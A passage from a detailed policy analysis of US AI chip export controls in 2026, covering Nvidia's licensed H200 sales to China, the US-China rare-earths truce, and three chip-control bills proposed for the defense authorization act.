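- The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reports. Some of the delayed business may still go ahead.
- CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower. This is its worst case, with data center operations disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction postponed, according to The Straits Times.
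- A former manager of a Malaysian data center project said that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen", as Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports. The manager, whom Mustaffa does not name, explained that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, half of it for Chinese clients.

The last estimate is the weakest because it comes from one anonymous person, and operators sometimes reserve power they never use. CIMB's estimate is the most useful for judging whether Malaysia will keep cooperating. A loss of 0.19 percentage points is small for an economy that grew 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but it would fall heavily on Johor. Data centers and cloud computing accounted for 35 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of the year.

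### Will customers switch to non-US chips?

Critics argue that the rule will push customers toward Chinese chips. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research expects Chinese technology companies to be severely short of computing power at first, but calls the rule "a massive long-term catalyst for decoupling", according to Mint's *People react to US AI chip curbs that threaten data centre boom*. Southeast Asian companies might also prefer a Chinese supplier to months of questions about their customers. The rule has been in force for less than three weeks, so these are mostly forecasts.

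The reply is that customers have few other chips to buy. AMD and Google are American, so switching to them would not avoid the rule. Huawei's share of AI chips in 2025 was only about 6 percent, and controls on chipmaking machines and memory slow its growth. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, extra demand will raise its prices and encourage it to invest, but will not quickly increase its output.

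Switching to Ascend chips also carries a legal risk. BIS warned in May 2025 that using them "risks violating" US export rules, Mondaq reports. A Malaysian operator that installed them could endanger its future supply of Nvidia chips.

The reply is therefore stronger for the next year or two than for the longer term. Chinese developers that lose access to rented chips become more dependable customers for Huawei, and their purchases can help pay for new factories. How much that matters will depend mainly on whether the controls on machines and memory hold.

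Chinese developers also have other ways to keep using American chips. The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because chips there have never left the country, so a Chinese company can still rent them. US officials can demand customer records directly from those operators, which makes these rentals easier to police than those in Johor. Smuggling would be much harder to police. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI, or roughly 1.5 million chips if each accounts for about a kilowatt. If the rule pushes more developers toward smuggled chips, the United States will lose the chance to have an operator cut them off.

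## What happens when the controlling state bargains with China?

The US government can relax chip controls as quickly as it can tighten them, because the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) do either without first inviting comments. Since July 2025 the Trump administration has used this power to let Nvidia and AMD sell China chips that it had previously blocked, in return for a share of the proceeds. It has also suspended an enforcement rule in exchange for supplies of rare earth metals. China has taken far fewer chips than the United States approved, and the rare earths deal has continued through short extensions.

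### The H20 and the 15 percent share

BIS blocked Nvidia's H20 by letter in April 2025, and three months later the government promised to license it again. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restrictions a "negotiating chip", according to RCR Wireless' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* (2025). By then Nvidia had taken a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and purchase commitments.

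In August, President Donald Trump said Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, down from the 20 percent he had first asked for. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308. The legal basis was doubtful, because ECRA bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a license application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists the authority to take such payments as a question for Congress.

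China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 over possible security flaws in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. The proposed tracking could help US officials find smuggled chips, but it also gave China an argument against buying licensed ones. Chinese officials then discouraged companies in China from buying the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October, which left little revenue to share.

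### Case-by-case licenses for the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the H100's peak speed with more memory, and nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). BIS changed its rules five weeks later. Under the new rule (Federal Register, 2026), it reviews applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming denial. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data to and from its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The table applies both limits to the manufacturers' figures.

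| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes, just |
| Nvidia GB200 (per chip) | 40,000 | 8,000 | No |

The exporter must also certify several things, including that:

- the sale will not delay any US customer's order or use factory capacity needed for US customers' chips;
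- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to US customers;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorized ones from using the chips over a network;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The volume limit is the easiest to check, because US officials can get Nvidia's and AMD's sales records. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites a Center for a New American Security estimate that the limit would allow about 900,000 chips. The laboratory test is also practical, but it confirms only that a chip is no more powerful than the exporter declared. The condition on the buyer's customers is much weaker. If a Chinese cloud company rents its H200s to a military institute, US officials would probably learn of it only from intelligence or an informant.

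The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data center in Malaysia, or if a reseller in a third country wants to send them to China.

### A tariff in place of a fee

For the H200, the government replaced the revenue share with a 25 percent import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them to the United States for inspection before they go to China. The tariff is due when the chips enter the United States, according to a Commerce Department official cited in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval To Sell H200 AI Chips In China*.

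In January 2026 Trump imposed the tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the national security tariff law. The Supreme Court's February ruling did not affect that law.

A court might still decide that a tariff on chips imported only to be re-exported amounts to an export tax. But someone would have to bring the case, and the companies that pay the tariff wanted to make the sales. Nvidia has little reason to challenge the arrangement that lets it sell H200s in China.

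### What BIS approved and what China received

Export license data are normally confidential, but ECRA lets Congress release them in some circumstances. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released data on AI chip licenses on November 19, 2026. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

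The approved sales include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, as The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports. All four companies are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). But the Pentagon listed three of the four only after BIS had approved the sales, and the list does not itself ban exports, as Head Topics' German-language article *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) points out.

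The committee also says that Nvidia asked to sell through intermediaries that may be fronts for chip smuggling. If they are, licensed sales would have supplied the networks that BIS is trying to shut down.

Deliveries lagged far behind the approvals. In February 2026 David Peters of BIS told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold a single H200 to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none had arrived. In July BIS head Jeffrey Kessler confirmed the first deliveries but said there had been "very few" (Quaggin, 2026).

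Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to October 25. But on November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to ship more, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She didn't explain why, so it is unclear whether Washington, Beijing or Nvidia ended the sales.

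Nobody has published the number of chips delivered. Chinese companies were ordering H200s at around $27,000 each in late 2025, according to *US Approves Nvidia H200 GPU Sales to China with Conditions*. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips, a tenth of the number BIS had approved.

For much of the year, the Chinese government was the main obstacle to H200 sales. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported in December 2025 that Chinese regulators had considered making companies buy Chinese chips as a condition of importing H200s. Early in 2026, regulators told technology companies to pause their orders, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in May that Beijing was blocking purchases to keep investment in its own industry.

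### The truce over rare earths

China can restrict exports too. It dominates the processing of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and factory machines. It also produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for expanded US chip controls.

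In late September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to majority-owned subsidiaries. On October 9 China announced much broader controls on rare earths. Like the US foreign direct product rule, they applied to goods made abroad. Exporters in other countries would have needed a Chinese license for some products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value.

The two governments backed down within weeks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the deal that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping made in South Korea. China suspended the October controls and promised general licenses for rare earths, gallium and other minerals. It also agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies and let exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory resume. The United States cut tariffs and suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year from November 10, about six weeks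 after it took effect.

Suspending the subsidiaries rule weakened US controls on AI chips less than controls on other goods, because any company with a Chinese parent needs a license for advanced chips whether or not the parent is listed. The suspension matters more when the listed company is not Chinese. For example, if BIS lists a Singaporean cloud company for suspected diversion, the company could set up a wholly owned subsidiary in a country where AI chips need no license. The rule would require suppliers to get a license to sell to that subsidiary, but while it is suspended, BIS has to discover the subsidiary and list it by name before a license is required.

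BIS can bring the Affiliates Rule back without further notice, so Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises exporters to keep checking who owns their customers. Large American companies may well do so, but a small reseller abroad has less reason to pay for checks that the rule does not currently require.

### After the Shenzhen meeting

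Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on November 19. The September talks extended the truce by only two months. US officials complained at the time that China was delivering less rare earth material than it had promised, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department released its rule on chips rented over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Bessent had complained the week before that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict certain chip exports to China. Trump had reportedly put off still tougher limits. When reporters asked about the split, he said it was not sensible to "insult China just before you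 get there", according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

China's Commerce Ministry said the US rule on remote access to advanced chips departed from what the two countries' leaders had agreed, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The Shenzhen summit produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology (EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026)), and the Chinese summary did not mention chips. But on November 24 China extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States (The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026)).

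| Suspended measure | Government | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List restrictions on majority-owned subsidiaries | United States | January 10, 2027 |
| Higher tariffs from the 2025 trade war | Both | January 10, 2027 |
| Rare earth controls announced in October 2025 | China | January 10, 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | China | January 27, 2027 |

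The January rule on H200 sales is outside this timetable and has no expiry date, so Nvidia could resume sales under it if both governments allowed them. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Have the sales brought income, dependence or leverage?

Supporters of licensed sales expect them to bring in money and keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. A company that switches from Nvidia's chips has to rewrite and retest much of the software it wrote for them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive when Trump approved H200 sales to China, argued that restrictions only help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Allowing sales would also let the United States threaten to stop them later.

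The tariff income has been modest. A 25 percent tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would raise about $600 million, if customs officers valued them at their sale price. That is more than twice BIS's annual budget, but the money goes to the Treasury and does not pay for inspectors. If China had bought all 879,000 approved chips at $27,000 each, the tariff would have raised nearly $6 billion.

The evidence is mixed on whether licensed sales keep China dependent on American chips. Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips, and had ordered more than 2 million H200s by the end of 2025, nearly three times Nvidia's stock. American supporters of the sales saw dependence as an advantage, but the Chinese government saw it as a danger and held purchases back for months. Licensed sales can slow the switch to Huawei only as far as Beijing permits, and Beijing can use them to cover a temporary shortage while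 Chinese factories expand.

Leverage is harder to judge. Neither government has announced any Chinese concession in return for the H200 approvals. The United States traded the subsidiaries rule, not the H200 approvals, for rare earths, and China has only partly kept its side of that bargain. Rare earth shipments remain far below their level before the 2025 trade war, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026).

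Supporters can point out that China still extended the minerals pause a week after the United States tightened its controls in November. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thinks Beijing is holding back because it sees Trump as its best hope of stopping further controls (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). Trump gave it another reason that month by suggesting China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years. But the truce also restrains Washington if Trump did delay tougher limits to protect his trip. China can also still retaliate, since the pauses on its mineral export controls expire in January.

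### Have they undermined the controls?

Critics object that the United States is supplying China with the computing power that the controls are meant to deny it. At a House hearing in January 2026, Mast said China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell to it freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). He sponsored the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block such sales.

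The approvals were large enough to support this objection. They exceeded Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and equaled nearly a third of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated China could use from all sources. Actual deliveries were much smaller, at around 89,000 H200s, which would add about 3 percent to ChinaTalk's total. That is still a lot of chips for one developer. In principle, they could do all the computing for DeepSeek's V3 model in a day and a half.

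China's own policy was a large part of why the number stayed low, and BIS cannot count on that policy continuing. If Beijing decided that it needed the chips more than it needed to protect Huawei, companies with unused licenses could place orders without further approval from Washington, unless BIS revoked the licenses first.

Critics also worry that other governments will see little point in policing sales that Washington is willing to license. In a Cold War precedent, Toshiba Machine stopped refusing Soviet orders after it learned that French companies were filling them. The Congressional Research Service reports a related concern among former US officials, who say the United States used to refuse to negotiate its security controls with China.

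Partner states did not relax enforcement in 2026. Taiwan announced plans to control AI servers, and Malaysia told its data centers to follow the new US rules. In July, Nvidia removed more than half its Asian customers from an internal list of approved buyers, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. But Taiwan and Malaysia also wanted good trade terms and a steady supply of chips, so they might have acted sooner or gone further if Washington had not approved the H200.

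The policy is particularly hard to explain to Southeast Asian governments. BIS approved 75,000 chips for Alibaba in China but refused applications by Alibaba and ByteDance for more than 1.1 million chips for data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those countries lose the investment, and the approved chips go to the country where US officials are least able to check their use. In Malaysia, a cooperative government could at least inspect the site or order the operator to disconnect a customer.

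## What would legislation add?

Congressional leaders have agreed to put three chip bills into this year's defense bill. The bills would mostly order the government to do things it can already do, but they would make it harder for a president to delay the controls, drop them or trade them away. A fourth bill, on rented chips, would give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a power it may not have.

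### How the bills reached the defense bill

The National Defense Authorization Act sets US military policy. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so lawmakers like to attach other measures to it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution says he expects President Donald Trump to sign almost anything in this year's bill because Trump wants more defense spending and money for the Iran war.

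The Senate's version of the defense bill included the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The House's version had nothing comparable as of November 23, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Pressure to include the three acts grew with the controversy over Nvidia and Megaspeed. On December 1, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of its chips had been diverted to China, according to *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* (The Business Times).

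On December 3 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to approve including the three bills, Maggie Eastland reports in Business Standard. Leaders had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it. The published versions date from April to July, and people familiar with the talks told Eastland that negotiators had changed little.

A similar bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips, but negotiators dropped it in 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Even an unsuccessful bill can influence what the executive does, though. BIS later put the act's core idea into the January 2026 rule on H200 sales, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

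### Location checks under the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exported data center chips to have a "chip security mechanism", a way to verify that nobody has diverted them to a country under a US arms embargo. The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives the Commerce Department these deadlines, counted from the day the bill becomes law:

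- 210 days to report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose;
- 270 days to publish draft regulations;
- one year to issue the final rule and start requiring the mechanisms.

The bill's text is broader than the location tracking that news reports usually describe. A landmark server could time the chip's replies, but regular on-site audits would also count, as would statements from a US-headquartered company that it still controls every chip. Commerce could require different mechanisms for different regions and buyers. The bill does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes or a kill switch for disabling chips remotely.

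The final rule "may" also require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is still where it should be, or when someone has tampered with it. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check for a fault. Because this requirement is optional, BIS could require location checks without requiring anyone to report a chip that stops replying. The checks would then lose much of their value, because a smuggler will normally keep a stolen chip from replying.

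The most useful provision may be one that lets Commerce keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, which no government does now. Commerce could demand the information from anyone who designs, sells, guards or distributes the chips.

BIS could build part of a worldwide chip-tracking system under existing law by attaching conditions to licenses. To cover countries where AI chips need no license, it could introduce a license requirement and exempt chips with an approved mechanism. But chip owners might argue in court that Congress never clearly authorized such a system. The bill would largely remove that argument.

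The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman. Nvidia's actions have since weakened that objection. On November 30 it said it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software if they are outside the United States. The software can track processors for US government audits, Eastland reports. Nvidia can impose this requirement by contract, without a new law, but it can drop the requirement later, and its contracts do not cover AMD's chips.

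The bill's main weakness is the delay. If it became law this month, Commerce would have until December 2027 to start requiring the mechanisms. At the recent growth rate of about 2.5 times a year, roughly 60 percent of all AI computing power sold by then would have been sold in the preceding 12 months. The requirement would apply to chips already abroad only when someone re-exported them or transferred them within a country.

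### Congressional review under the AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a role in licensing AI chip sales to China and several other countries. The House bill as introduced would require Commerce to notify the relevant committees at least 30 days before approving some of these sales. Lawmakers could block a sale during that time by joint resolution, Kasanmascheff reports. The president can veto a joint resolution, so blocking a sale he supported would normally take a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

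The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, also requires 30 days' notice but contains no special procedure for blocking a license. With or without such a procedure, Congress would mainly gain information about who was buying the chips, how many they wanted and on what conditions, and its committees would get it while there was still time to object.

That would have made a difference in 2026, when BIS had approved 879,000 chips for China by May but the public did not learn the total until November. Lawmakers also did not learn until December that Chinese companies had commented on the planned license conditions. Commerce had shared a draft with Nvidia, which asked Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly others for feedback. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, then presented the companies' position on a call with US agencies, according to a committee summary of his testimony described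 in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). It is unclear whether Commerce accepted any of the companies' changes. The executive could give Congress this information voluntarily, but only a law can require it to.

The April bill would have required Commerce to certify, before approving a sale, that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support Chinese military or intelligence capabilities, even indirectly. US officials could rarely verify that inside China, so the requirement might have worked as a ban. The bill would also have ended all existing licenses. Banks' summary of the July version lists certifications that are easier to make, such as that a sale will not reduce supplies for American customers.

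The Act also bans the most powerful chips outright. The April text sets the limit at a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, which bans the GB200 but not the H200. For chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, the limit drops to 4,800, so Nvidia could not design a new chip just below 21,000 for the Chinese market, the way it designed the H20 to stay below an earlier threshold.

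The ban would change little at first, because BIS already presumes it will deny license applications for the GB200. It would stop Trump from offering such chips to China in a deal, but the latest version is reportedly guaranteed to last only 18 months. If it took effect this month, it could expire around June 2028, about seven months before his term ends. Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, so he might lose little by signing the ban.

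### The legal doubt over rented chips

BIS's November 2026 rule treats a change in who uses a data center's chips as an in-country transfer. An operator could argue in court that BIS is really regulating a service, which the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) does not clearly allow.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would settle most of that doubt. As Kasanmascheff explains, it would let Commerce require a license for remote access itself if using the equipment could seriously endanger US national security or foreign policy. BIS would no longer need to show that anything had been transferred. Depending on the final wording, BIS might also be able to control Chinese customers' use of chips inside the United States, which the November rule does not cover.

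The Act is not one of the three bills that leaders agreed to attach. But the White House has added provisions on foreign data centers to the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The final text will determine whether those provisions give BIS the same authority. Under either bill, an operator could still hide its customers from BIS, and US officials would still need the host government's help to search the operator's records.

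### Chipmaking machines under the MATCH Act

The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. Its main targets are ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon and Canon in Japan, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) lays out a timetable:

1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments list the equipment and the Chinese facilities to control. The list must include all immersion lithography machines that use deep ultraviolet light.
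2. Within 90 days, they brief Congress on their talks with allied supplier countries and the incentives they could offer.
3. Within 150 days, they certify that each ally has adopted matching controls, or that diplomacy has failed.
4. If diplomacy has failed, Commerce extends US jurisdiction to that ally's equipment. This could cover a machine with any American content, or one containing a chip presumed to have been made with US technology.

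The departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally that was already taking concrete steps. If the bill became law at the end of December, the deadline would fall at the end of May 2027, or in late August with the full extension. Commerce could lift the extra controls once the ally adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its own.

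BIS could do nearly all of this now by ending the exemptions from the foreign direct product rule that it gave Japan and the Netherlands in December 2024. The bill would make the controls mandatory, and ChinaTalk emphasizes that no later administration could drop them on its own.

Negotiators have already softened the provision on servicing. The April text would have required Commerce to refuse licenses for servicing restricted machines in the listed Chinese facilities. The latest version requires US permission but does not ban the work, Eastland reports. A president could therefore let ASML keep servicing its machines there by approving the licenses.

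### Would a deadline help negotiators?

Supporters of the MATCH Act want to end the long wait for the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing advanced chipmaking machines in China. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), from an advocacy group that endorses the bill, presents the bill's 150-day deadline as a way to close this gap between allies' controls.

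A deadline in law could strengthen US negotiators because they would have little power to waive it. At present, a Dutch official can reasonably expect the US government to postpone a threat or trade it for something else. Under the bill, ASML would probably lose the sales even if the Netherlands refused, so the Netherlands might prefer to control them under its own law.

The ally's choice depends on four things. Let *v* be the value of the Chinese business at stake, *q* the chance that the United States imposes its controls if the ally refuses, *c* the cost to the ally of having a foreign regulator control its companies, and *r* the damage from Chinese retaliation if the ally adopts the controls itself. Assume that China retaliates only against controls the ally chose. The ally then does better by agreeing if:

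*q* > (*v* + *r*) / (*v* + *c*)

Suppose the business is worth $10 billion to an ally, US regulation would cost it another $4 billion, and retaliation for agreeing to controls would cost it $1 billion. The ally should agree if it thinks the chance of US controls is above 79 percent. A legal deadline could convince it that the chance is that high, where a vague threat might not. If retaliation would cost $5 billion, however, the ally should refuse even if it is sure US controls are coming, and let Washington impose them and take the blame.

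Opponents see the deadline as coercion. When European governments resisted the US pipeline controls in 1982, President Ronald Reagan lifted them within months. Under the MATCH Act, a president in the same position could not lift the controls until the ally had adopted equivalent ones, unless Congress changed the law. The Senate bill itself calls a diplomatic agreement "the best and most sustainable path".

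ASML seems unlikely to defy the United States outright, because it expects only about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China and relies on American technology. Resentment could still weaken enforcement, because the United States also needs voluntary help from the Netherlands and Japan, such as customs data and tips about suspicious buyers. The delay would also give Chinese factories at least five months to stockpile machines, as they did before the Dutch and Japanese controls took effect in 2023.

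### Statutory and executive control

The table separates what the government could already do from what only Congress can provide.

| Bill | What the executive could already do | What needs Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require audits or location checks through rules and licenses | A binding deadline; clear authority for a worldwide record of chips |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban the most powerful chips; inform Congress voluntarily | A ban the president cannot lift early; compulsory notice of licenses |
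| MATCH Act | Negotiate with allies; extend US jurisdiction over their machines | A duty to act by a deadline; limits on relaxing the controls |
| Remote Access Security Act | Control chips supplied to a data center or put to a new use there | Clear authority over the rental itself |

Congress can also pay for more inspectors, create new crimes and raise penalties, but the published texts of the three attached bills do none of these things. The Chip Security Act treats violations as breaches of ECRA, so the existing penalties apply. More money for BIS depends on a separate spending bill.

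Supporters mainly want lasting controls. The Business Times says the bills would create law "that a future president could not trade away over dinner". The risk is that mistakes written into law are also hard to undo. In 1998, Congress used the defense bill to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. According to Townhall, foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. Congress did not give the president back the power to relax those rules until January 2013.

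Townhall warns of the same outcome for AI chips, noting that Huawei shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But the Chinese government discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips for much of that time, so US controls cannot explain all of Huawei's growth. Chipmaking machines without any American content would also be much harder to build than satellites without American parts.

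A statute would not necessarily stop BIS from tightening controls quickly. The MATCH Act expressly preserves the agency's powers under ECRA, so BIS could still issue a rule within days. The bills mostly restrict the loosening of controls, which matters if China cuts off rare earths and the president wants to offer a quick concession in return. He could still bargain with tariffs, the suspended rule on subsidiaries and, after notifying Congress, licenses for less powerful chips.

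A law also cannot guarantee enforcement. ChinaTalk expects the administration to do only the minimum if the MATCH Act forces it to police allied companies. Existing controls have the same problem. According to The Straits Times, Reuters reported in November that a blacklisted Chinese university with close ties to the military had bought H200s the month before, despite US export restrictions on it.
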